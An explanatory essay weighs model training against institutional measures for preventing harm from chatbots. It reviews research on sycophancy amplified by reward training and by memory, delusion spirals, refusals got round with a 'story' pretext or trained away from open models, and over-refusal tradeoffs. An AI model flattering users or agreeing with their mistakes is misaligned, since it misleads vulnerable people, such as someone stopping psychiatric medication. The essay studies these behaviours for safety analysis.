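# Technical safety versus social and institutional factors in preventing harm from deployed chatbots

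## How a chatbot reaches its users and where harm can arise

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. The most widely used ones today, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are trained on a very large amount of text and compose replies one word or word fragment at a time. People ask them about homework, tax and illness, and some talk to them for company. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and 1.2 billion that September, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If a conversation went badly wrong for one in a million of those users each week, 1,200 people a week would be affected.

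Many of these conversations are personal. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites Pew surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. In the same surveys, 14% of adults used them for companionship or emotional support. A few users have died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and others have come to believe things that are plainly false.

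After such a case, some people look for the fault in the software and favour technical safety, which means changing what a chatbot says or does through training, filters or other software. Others look at human factors, meaning what users bring to a chatbot and do with its answers, or at institutional factors, meaning the incentives, decisions, procedures and laws of companies, schools, health services, police, courts and regulators. The question is which kind of measure prevents more harm. Hardly anyone thinks one kind is enough. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk.

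Another school of thought rejects the division between technical and social factors. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf trace the word "sociotechnical" to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The miners had worked in small, stable teams, paid by the weight of coal they dug, until the owner installed large machines that were expected to raise output. The machines broke up the teams, and the resulting discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute concluded that the machinery and the miners' way of working formed a single system, and that changing only one of them could not fix it. A sociotechnical view of chatbots likewise treats harm as the joint product of the software and the people, organisations and rules around it.

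### One message and the model that receives it

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he feels well again, has stopped taking his psychiatric medication, and thinks this was the right decision. Ideally, the chatbot would tell him kindly that stopping suddenly can be dangerous and that he should call his doctor. Whether it does depends on choices that several parties made, some of them years earlier.

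The developer, the company that trains the model, made the earliest ones. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model text from books and websites and adjusts it until it predicts the next word well. Developers scrape most of this text from the internet, and JCOTS points out that popular training datasets contain a good deal of abusive material and that only around 7% of the world's languages have a strong presence online. The resulting model can continue almost any text. It might continue the man's message in the style of a medical leaflet, or of a forum post cheering him on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

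### Training on human feedback

Their remedy, which they developed at OpenAI, had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
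3. The model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works so well that contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the model was also trained to match the 40 contractors' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues stated that they had aligned it with a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not with any broader notion of human values.

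A little mathematics shows how a mild taste for pleasing answers can grow in the process. The usual reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If raters choose A six times in ten, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap between the scores is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. The third step reweights the model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of this step, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

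Suppose that before this step the model responds to the man's message by agreeing with him 20% of the time and correcting him 80% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer six times in ten. With $\beta = 1$, the model now agrees 27% of the time. With $\beta = 5$ it agrees 66% of the time, and with $\beta = 10$, 94%. This can happen even if no rater is fond of flattery. If raters lean towards correction instead, a large $\beta$ drives agreement towards zero.

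This failure is called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. To test whether real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then sampled many replies and kept the top-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

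It is less clear how far the raters themselves are to blame. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic, and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win, and no single feature changed the odds much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question at Meta with three datasets, and also considered whether the user was right. Preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples annotators in five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was warranted.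 Where the user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement therefore depends a great deal on whom the developer asks and what it asks them to judge, which are management decisions as much as technical ones.

Developers also have other models grade replies against a written rubric, in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rubrics for pleasant-sounding values such as supportiveness, and some of the rubrics rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". A small model trained on 20 rubrics for such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked the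 20 values because they expected them to cause problems.

Users' preferences also favor sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Commercial developers therefore combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects the result. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had made ChatGPT too eager to please.

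### From the model to the man's screen

The man uses a deployed system, not the model alone. The system includes the model, its interface, instructions, filters, memory and monitoring, and the company that operates it. That company, the operator, may be the model's developer, as with ChatGPT, or a school or therapy app that pays to use someone else's model.

The operator's first means of control is the system prompt, text that the software places before every conversation. A health app could use it to direct all questions about medication to a pharmacist. A companion app could use it to make the chatbot affectionate and never preachy, which could harm a user who needs a warning. Developers limit what operators can do with the system prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither operators nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults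 that they can. Under this scheme, a user can have the chatbot mock him, but a hard rule forbids it to help him build a bomb.

The next layer is filters, which are separate programs, run by the developer or the operator, that check each incoming message and outgoing reply and can block either one or flag it for a person to review. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare such layers with the safety controls on aircraft and in hospitals, where several barriers have to fail before anyone gets hurt. They also raise a standard engineering concern about layers, common mode failure, in which several barriers fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. The man's message would probably pass every filter because it contains no threat and touches on no forbidden subject.

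If the product has a memory, the software may also add notes from the user's earlier conversations. These notes often help, but they can also make the chatbot more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real use from 38 people and then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. A memory profile of the user raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found that a short profile of the user placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with a range of 0.3 to 21.4 points across models. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) attributes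 much of the problem to software condensing old chats into notes, since models that reread the whole history were less sycophantic. All three studies used response measures, which score how well a chatbot answers, and none followed users to see whether anyone came to harm.

The operator also controls the interface. JCOTS lists features that keep people talking: follow-up questions at the end of each reply, daily streaks, and expressions of sadness when the user says goodbye. It links these features to dependence but acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that they cause harm across whole populations. The interface also includes the thumbs-up button, through which a user's reaction can become training data for the next model.

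### The user and the people around him

The man partly controls what happens next, and the way he wrote has already influenced the reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied how open the writer of each test message seemed to disagreement. Without any memory or profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages that did not invite other views, compared with 14.0% of those that did.

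A chatbot user may have family and a doctor, and beyond them are crisis lines, police, courts and regulators. These people and institutions control what help the user gets and what the company must answer for, but they normally cannot see the conversation. They learn of it if the user or the company tells them. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an extra mental health professional. Escalation means passing a detected danger to someone who can act on it, such as a reviewer, relative, crisis service or the police.

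### Three kinds of harm

Harm can take three forms, and they call for different remedies.

- **Accidental harm** comes from wrong or unsafe advice, as when the chatbot tells the man that stopping his medication was sensible.
- **Intentional harm** comes from misuse by the user, as when someone gets a chatbot to help build a bomb.
- **Cumulative harm** is dependence or delusion that builds up over many conversations. Jain and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who, over 300 hours of conversation, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero.

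A filter that checks one message at a time has a fair chance of catching the bomb request, but it is likely to miss the harm in the 300 hours of conversation because each reply may look innocuous by itself. Real cases also mix the three kinds of harm. For example, if the man's chatbot praises his decision every night for a month, the harm is both accidental and cumulative.

### Four groups of safeguards

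A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from contributing to harm. It helps to sort safeguards by what they act on.

| Group | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Choice of training text, instructions to raters, a training penalty for agreeing with mistakes | Developer |
| Product | System prompt, filters, limits on memory, reminders to take a break | Operator, within the developer's rules |
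| Company | Tests before release, withdrawal of a bad update, staff who review flagged conversations | Management |
| Public institutions | Laws, lawsuits, lessons in schools, crisis services, policing | Legislators, courts and public agencies |

Technical safety covers the model group and the software in the product group. McDermid and colleagues make a related distinction between "upstream" safety, which concerns a model's general capabilities, and "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in the setting where people use it. Users have no separate row because measures reach them through the other groups, such as through a warning on the screen or a lesson at school.

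Some measures belong to more than one group, and age checks are the clearest example. A legislature may require them, the company chooses the method, and the product carries it out by asking for a birthdate, estimating age from behaviour or requiring an identity document. A weak method can undermine a strict law. Escalation depends on even more people, since after a filter flags a conversation, an employee has to judge it serious and someone outside the company has to respond.

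## The arguments for putting the model first and for putting institutions first

People who put institutions first rely on four independent arguments, about what a model can know about a request, what a hostile user can do to a model, how accidents happen, and who decides what counts as safe. Any one of them might prove that model work is insufficient, meaning that some harm would remain even if developers trained the model as well as anyone could. Proving that model work matters less than institutional work is much harder, because it requires estimating how much harm each prevents.

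### The context argument

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email reminding a colleague of a deadline and telling her to open the attachment. If the attachment is a schedule, the email is ordinary office work, but if it contains malicious software, the email is phishing, a fraud that tricks people into opening something harmful. The wording is the same either way, and the chatbot never receives the attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

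Their argument has three premises:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation.
2. Users choose which facts to reveal, and a user with bad intentions will hide the telling ones.
3. Refusing everything that might be harmful would cost honest users too much.

If all three hold, the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. The main defences against phishing, for example, are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore still get material from a model that never wrote a falsehood.

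A correction to the essay shows that the third premise does not always hold. Narayanan and Kapoor had first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception that a model could refuse to generate whatever the context. A reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented. They agreed, but added that many developers block all nude images and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff. A model can therefore prevent a harm without information about the context if little is lost by refusing the whole category.

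Developers might also supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless or harmful, and proposes that companies verify who their users are, either through an employer or university or with identity checks like those at a bank. The software would sort each answer into a risk category and then check whether the user may receive it. A verified virologist could get an answer that an unverified user could not. The scheme would need both institutions that vouch for users and software that enforces the access rules.

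The argument is weaker for the man who stopped taking his psychiatric medication, because he told the chatbot the fact that mattered. The chatbot cannot know whether his doctor approved, but advice to call the doctor is sound either way. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they write that studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed medical or legal advice. They also deny that aligning models is useless. The argument applies partly to delusions, since a user who is losing touch with reality may not mention that he has stopped sleeping or quit his job, while his family may know both. There is a good case for putting outside defences first against misuse like phishing, but it does not extend to bad advice.

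### The intent argument

Model alignment means training a model to behave as its developers want, mainly through RLHF. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, 2023) argues that the value of alignment depends on what the user is trying to do and can afford.

They consider alignment a great success for ordinary users who mean no harm. Alignment made it possible to offer a chatbot to the public. The older GPT-3 would produce bigoted text if someone merely typed "Two Muslims walked into a". Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Meta released its Galactica model and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense.

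Alignment is one of several defences against casual misusers, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages. The company can also scan for suspicious requests and close accounts. But Narayanan and colleagues call alignment pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. Such a person can take an open model, whose files anybody may download, and pay someone to train its refusals away. Nobody can recall the open models already in circulation, so society has to defend the places where attackers would use the output, such as social media.

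Here the argument does lead to the conclusion that model work matters less, at least for attacks that an open model can support. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents little. But deaths, delusions and bad advice seldom involve such an attacker. A distressed teenager who gets round a refusal by saying that his question is for a story has no budget and no other model ready to use. He resembles the casual misuser, and a model that was harder to fool might protect him.

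The essay's praise of alignment also needs qualifying, because the essay dates from 2023 and is mostly about offensive text. Excessive agreement is also an accidental harm, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia showed that RLHF can make it worse. Narayanan and colleagues did warn that some aligned chatbots had still been harmful, and that alignment doesn't help if the product idea itself is creepy.

### The systems argument

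*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI what engineers have learned from decades of studying accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*; AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. The paper's central claim comes from system safety, a discipline that the engineer Nancy Leveson did much to develop. The claim is that safety is emergent. Like a traffic jam, it arises from how the parts are arranged and not from any one part. An accident can therefore happen even when every component does what its designers specified.

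Leveson's method, called STAMP, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, and what information comes back to them. They then search the map for hazards, states that can easily lead to a loss, and either redesign the system to remove each hazard or add a control. In the medication example, the loss might be a relapse. The hazard would be that the chatbot is encouraging the man while nobody who could step in knows, and the map would show that the company gets no information about what happens to him.

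Adding controls is not always wise. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are a normal product of complex systems, and some researchers think that extra controls only add complexity. Leveson answers that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model, and Kroll and colleagues accept this view. By this standard, a company that adds a new filter after each scandal may not be making its chatbot much safer.

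#### How the Chernobyl reactor exploded

One of the disasters that Kroll and colleagues use is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explained the accident that year and revised its explanation in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The two accounts together give this sequence:

1. **The design.** When cooling water in the reactor turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up, which produced more heat and more steam. The control rods, which slow the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel and briefly sped up the reaction there. In some conditions the emergency brake worked at first as an accelerator.
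2. **The warning.** Engineers discovered the fault in the rods at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. Many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.
3. **The delay.** On 25 April the staff were to test equipment connected with a turbine. The plant put the test off for many hours, because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. A late shift ended up running it.
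4. **The improvisation.** The reactor's power collapsed, and the operators could not bring it back to the planned 700 megawatts of heat. They went ahead at 200, with almost all the control rods raised. The rules required a minimum reserve of rods in the core, but the computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators did not know how much this limit mattered for safety.
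5. **The explosion.** As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps it powered. Less water flowed, more of it boiled, and the reaction accelerated. The emergency rods entered the core and probably gave the reaction its decisive push.

Kroll and colleagues present Chernobyl as a disaster in which no specific component failed and investigators found no departure from procedure. The IAEA's 1986 report, however, relied on Soviet officials who blamed the operators almost entirely. Its later revision cleared the operators of several supposed violations, but still found that they had let the reserve of control rods fall below the minimum and had changed the test plan on the spot without approval. The revision also called the design of the rods faulty.

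Chernobyl is still a good example of institutional failure, though a poor example of sound parts combining badly. Engineers had known for three years that one part was dangerous, but the organisations responsible neither replaced it nor made sure that operators understood the danger. The Soviet regulator was too weak to force them to do either. Yet most of the remedies the IAEA lists changed the reactors. Engineers added neutron-absorbing material, used more enriched fuel, made the emergency rods faster and put a display of the rod reserve in the control room. Better rods might have prevented the explosion even under the same hurried managers, although the IAEA notes that other weaknesses in the design could have caused an almost identical accident.

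#### From reactors to chatbots

A chatbot could do harm even when every part works. The reward model might correctly predict that raters like a warm answer, the memory feature might retrieve a note that a user has been feeling better, the filter might detect no forbidden content, and a follow-up question might keep him talking. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes filters that block disallowed content on these grounds, since long conversations can weaken a model's safety training in ways its developers did not anticipate. The essay compares the focus on single components to the rebuilding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where a $14.5 billion flood control system addressed the broken levee but not the depleted public services that had contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

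The problems with long conversations are a good reason to test whole conversations with the chatbot's memory switched on. But developers can run those tests themselves and retrain the model on the results. A fault in how two pieces of software interact is still a technical fault, so the claim that safety is a property of the whole system does not by itself show that institutions should come first.

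Kroll and colleagues support the case for putting institutions first with a list of conditions that recur before disasters, including constant haste, rewards for growth, and staff who hide bad news. Under commercial pressure, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in ways that pilots did not know about. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that a rise in interest rates could do serious damage, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Organisations also shift blame onto whoever is nearest. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues expect that a nurse who fails to catch a medical chatbot's mistake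 would be blamed in the same way.

All of these cases ended badly, which limits what we can conclude from them. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster exist widely in the information technology sector, but many hurried, growth-minded firms in that sector have never had a catastrophe. Measuring how much haste adds to the risk would require comparing hurried firms with careful ones. Kroll and colleagues also concede that work on components is necessary, that little research has examined whether popular practices such as documenting datasets make systems safer, and that managers cannot install a safety culture as they would an operating system. They cite with approval STAMP's ranking of remedies, which places redesigning a system to eliminate the hazard at the top.

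One of their examples does show an institution succeeding. Large internet companies keep their services running by setting an error budget, an agreed allowance for downtime. Once a service uses it up, the company holds back new features until reliability recovers. Executives can override the rule, but doing so has consequences. The rule works partly because outages lose the company money and damage its reputation. Users like sycophancy, however, so a company may have little reason to adopt a similar rule against it. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety runs against a firm's interests, the pressure must come from outside, for instance from regulation. This is their paper's best reason for thinking that better training methods will go unused unless institutions change.

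### The agenda argument

Before anyone can make a model safer, someone has to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) objected to leaving these decisions to a technical field. They observed that large AI companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers.

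In practice the developer usually decides. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that companies' safety frameworks measure what a model can do and how tightly it is contained, and that the companies choose what counts as sufficient. The paper describes this as security rather than safety, but accepts that keeping dangerous tools from a model can lower real risk. Georgetown Law (2025) raises a similar concern about the figures OpenAI published on troubling conversations. The company did not explain its method in detail and warned that later figures might not be comparable. It had consulted mental health professionals, but Georgetown could not tell whether they were independent or could influence a decision that would cost the company money.

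Some disputes about safety are disputes about values. If an adult asks a chatbot how to fast for five days, one doctor might want it to answer frankly, because the person will probably fast anyway, while another might want it to refuse. More training data cannot settle which doctor is right, and the 40 contractors who ranked answers for OpenAI had no special authority to do so either.

But even a perfectly representative committee would need a model that behaved as it had decided. The argument shows that technical work depends on a choice that engineers have no special right to make, but it doesn't establish how much harm either kind of work prevents. It also matters less in the clearest cases, since hardly anyone would want a chatbot to congratulate a man for suddenly stopping his psychiatric medication.

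### The chatbot itself as the hazard

Some critics think the problem starts with the decision to present AI as a conversation partner. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Users felt understood even though they knew it was a program. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that brief use could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

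Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the way chatbots present answers leads people to rely on them more. A search engine returns a list of sources that users have to compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer without showing how it got there. Users treat the answer as authoritative and check it less, and over time they lose some of their ability to judge for themselves. Employers and schools then make chatbots routine, which attracts more investment and deepens people's reliance on them. Ghosh and colleagues would put more effort into tools built for particular tasks, and they point to older specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The consumer group Public Citizen goes further and calls companion chatbots defective products because emotional attachment to them raises the risk of mental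 health crises and suicide.

If they are right, a more accurate model could make matters worse by giving users more reason to trust it blindly. ELIZA provides some support for this, because it had the effect without a language model or any training on human feedback. The evidence for the rest of the chain is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues assemble it from many separate studies and describe no experiment that follows the chain from the interface to an injury. A direct test would give some users a chat window and others a page of several sourced answers, both produced by the same model, then compare what happened to them. Conversation can also protect users. A man who would never look up the risks of stopping his medication might mention in passing to a chatbot that he is stopping, which gives the chatbot a chance to warn him.

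The interface argument fits neither camp well. The interface is software, but retraining the model won't turn a companion app into a search page, and the company decides what to sell.

### The case for the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it. He wrote that working out where to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either option are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor list exceptions of their own, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They still disagree about where to look first, and there are three reasons to look at the model.

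A correction to a model reaches everyone who uses that model. Suppose again that conversations go badly wrong for 1,200 ChatGPT users a week. If retraining prevented a fifth of these cases, it would spare 240 people a week. A school programme that reached 5% of users would spare at most 60, assuming all users face the same risk.

That last condition is doubtful. If most of the harm fell on a small group, such as people with a history of psychosis, a programme run by their clinics could reach most of the cases while covering very few users. A model change that reaches many users also exposes many users to any mistakes in it, as happened when OpenAI released its overly agreeable update. And a fix to ChatGPT doesn't help someone who uses a different company's chatbot.

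**Speed.** Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World* that standards can take years to develop or change and may lag behind the technology. Public education is also slow, because new users keep arriving and must learn the same lessons. Legislatures have recently moved faster. JCOTS counts around 100 chatbot bills in American legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law, although signing a bill does not immediately change what a chatbot says. A developer can act within days if it knows what to fix and wants to fix it, but the designers of the Chernobyl reactor knew about a dangerous flaw for three years before the accident and did not fix it.

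Many institutional measures work only by changing the software. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod in a car. If the rod meets a safety standard and someone then abolishes the standard, the car is as safe as before. On this view, a rule prevents harm only if it changes the rod or the manufacturer's choice of rod.

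Proposals about chatbots often include rules that depend on technical methods. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports on researchers who studied conversations that spiral into delusion. The researchers recommend that developers test for such spirals and perhaps add filters to detect them, and that lawmakers set standards for flagging sensitive conversations. Those standards would be of little use without software that can recognise such conversations. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues more broadly about much more advanced AI. A law can require a safety check before release, but a system's behaviour in testing is not a reliable guide to its behaviour afterwards, so the law depends on a technical method that does not yet exist. Chatbots are an easier case because a company can watch for trouble after release and withdraw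 a bad update, but it still needs some way to measure and reduce sycophancy before it can obey a rule against it.

The dependence is mutual. The commenter who gave the example of the metal rod adds that it would be foolish to use the rod without the standard, since the driver would have no good reason to trust it. Other institutional measures do not depend on the model. A doctor who asks patients whether they discuss their treatment with a chatbot could help the man even if the chatbot had told him the wrong thing, and so could a crisis line that answers at night. But when a law forces a developer to retrain its model, neither the law nor the retraining would have prevented the harm alone, so crediting each with the full effect would count the same prevented harm twice.

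## What it means for one factor to matter more

People who say that institutions matter more than models, or models more than institutions, may be making any of four claims:

1. **Frequency.** The factor appears in more incidents.
2. **Total prevention.** Changing the factor would prevent more harm.
3. **Return on effort.** The next dollar or hour spent on the factor would prevent more harm.
4. **Control.** The factor decides whether anyone uses the other one at all.

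Which factor matters more can depend on whether we compare how often each one is present or how easily each one can be changed. Loneliness might be present in most cases where someone comes to depend on a chatbot, yet the company may have no way to cure it. A faulty memory feature might be present in far fewer cases but take a week to repair.

Ranking the causes of an injury is difficult partly because an injury usually needs several causes at once. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call a complete set of causes a sufficient cause and each member of the set a component cause. How strong one component looks depends on how common the others are. If a chatbot praises people for stopping their psychiatric medication, the same chatbot will probably lead to more relapses in a town where nobody checks on them than in one where a nurse phones every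 week.

### A simple model of harm

For harm that starts with a bad answer, a rough formula is

$$H = N \times b \times i \times u$$

Here $H$ is the number of injuries, $N$ is the number of risky conversations, and $b$ is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot gives a bad answer. The variable $i$ is the chance that a bad answer leads to injury if nobody steps in, and $u$ is the share of these dangerous cases that nobody interrupts in time.

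The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has a million risky conversations a year and answers 10% of them badly. Of those bad answers, 2% would lead to an injury if nobody intervened, but relatives, doctors or company staff prevent half of those injuries. That leaves 1,000 injuries a year.

Each safeguard acts on a different term. Retraining lowers $b$, teaching users to check advice lowers $i$, and escalation lowers $u$. Because the terms multiply, halving any of them halves the harm, but some are harder to halve than others. Halving $u$ in the example means interrupting three quarters of the dangerous cases instead of half. If people interrupted only 5% of them to begin with, they would have to interrupt more than 50% to halve $u$.

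Suppose a model fix prevents 70% of the 1,000 injuries by cutting bad answers from 10% to 3%, and an escalation scheme halves whatever remains. The fix alone would leave 300 injuries and the scheme alone would leave 500. Together they would leave 150, preventing 850.

Each of the four claims gets a different answer here:

- **Frequency** gives a tie. All 1,000 injuries involved both a bad answer and a failure to interrupt.
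- **Total prevention** favours the model fix, which would prevent 700 injuries by itself, against 500 for the scheme.
- **Return on effort** depends on cost. If the fix costs $70 million and the scheme $10 million, the fix prevents 10 injuries per million dollars and the scheme prevents 50. Even with the fix already in place, the scheme would prevent 15. These are averages, and the next million may achieve less if the easy work comes first.
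- **Control** may favour something else entirely. If the company will pay for neither measure until a regulator orders it to, all 850 depend on the order. But an order that nobody knew how to carry out would prevent none.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including dependence that builds up without any single bad answer. It also assumes that changing one term does not affect the others, but users might check a more reliable chatbot's answers less often. If a fix cut bad answers by 70% but made each remaining one three times as likely to injure someone, total harm would fall by only 10%.

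### Dividing the credit

The model fix alone prevents 700 of the 1,000 injuries and the scheme alone prevents 500, which adds up to 1,200. Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that the shares of a disease attributed to several risk factors can add up to more than 100%. Smoking, inactivity and poor diet may all have contributed to the same case of heart disease, which then counts towards all three.

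Counting the measures one after another avoids the double counting, but then the order matters:

| Order of counting | Credit to model fix | Credit to escalation scheme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fix first | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| Scheme first | 350 | 500 | 850 |
| Average of the two | 525 | 325 | 850 |

Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, study this problem with data on strokes. A sequential attributable fraction is the further reduction in disease from removing one risk factor after others have been removed. It changes with the order of removal, while the total for all the factors does not. Averaging over every possible order gives each factor a single figure. Two measures can be ordered in only two ways, but the ten risk factors in the stroke data can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the researchers average over a random sample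 of those orders.

The facts don't require using the average, though it looks fair. If the two measures work independently, the 850 prevented injuries fall into three groups: 350 preventable only by the model fix, 150 only by the scheme, and 350 by either alone. Averaging splits the credit for the last group equally, but that credit could also go entirely to whichever measure came first, or be divided according to cost. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* instead assigns weights to classes of causal combinations, so that the weights add up to 100%.

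One factor sometimes works through another. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a change in diet can lower blood pressure, so part of the diet's benefit comes from the lower blood pressure. Similarly, when a law forces a company to retrain its model, part of the law's benefit comes from the retraining.

Most decisions do not require dividing the credit. A company that has already fixed its model and is considering the escalation scheme needs to know that the scheme would prevent another 150 injuries. A company that can afford only one of the two measures should compare 700 with 500, and then look at the costs.

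### Seat belts

A seat belt is a technical safeguard that works only if people fasten it, so its benefit to the population is roughly its effectiveness multiplied by the share of people who wear it. *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a survey by the American road safety agency NHTSA, reports that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by 45%, and that 91.3% of front-seat occupants wore one. Multiplying the two gives a 41% reduction in deaths compared with nobody wearing a belt.

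The reduction was much smaller before states passed belt laws. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, gives belt use in 1984 only as "less than 60 percent", which makes the reduction less than 27%. By 2012 use had reached 86%, and the reduction was 39%. Much of this change came between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws led millions of people to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years. This was the only abrupt improvement in Kahane's index of vehicle risk, which covers more than half a century.

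Seat belts and seat belt laws each depended on the other to be effective. The laws would have been useless in cars without belts, and before the laws, millions of people left their belts unfastened. The laws also achieved a lot for the effort at the time because cars already had belts. The remaining differences between states are smaller. In 2025, belt use was 91.9% in states where police could stop a driver just for an unfastened belt and 88.7% in other states, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

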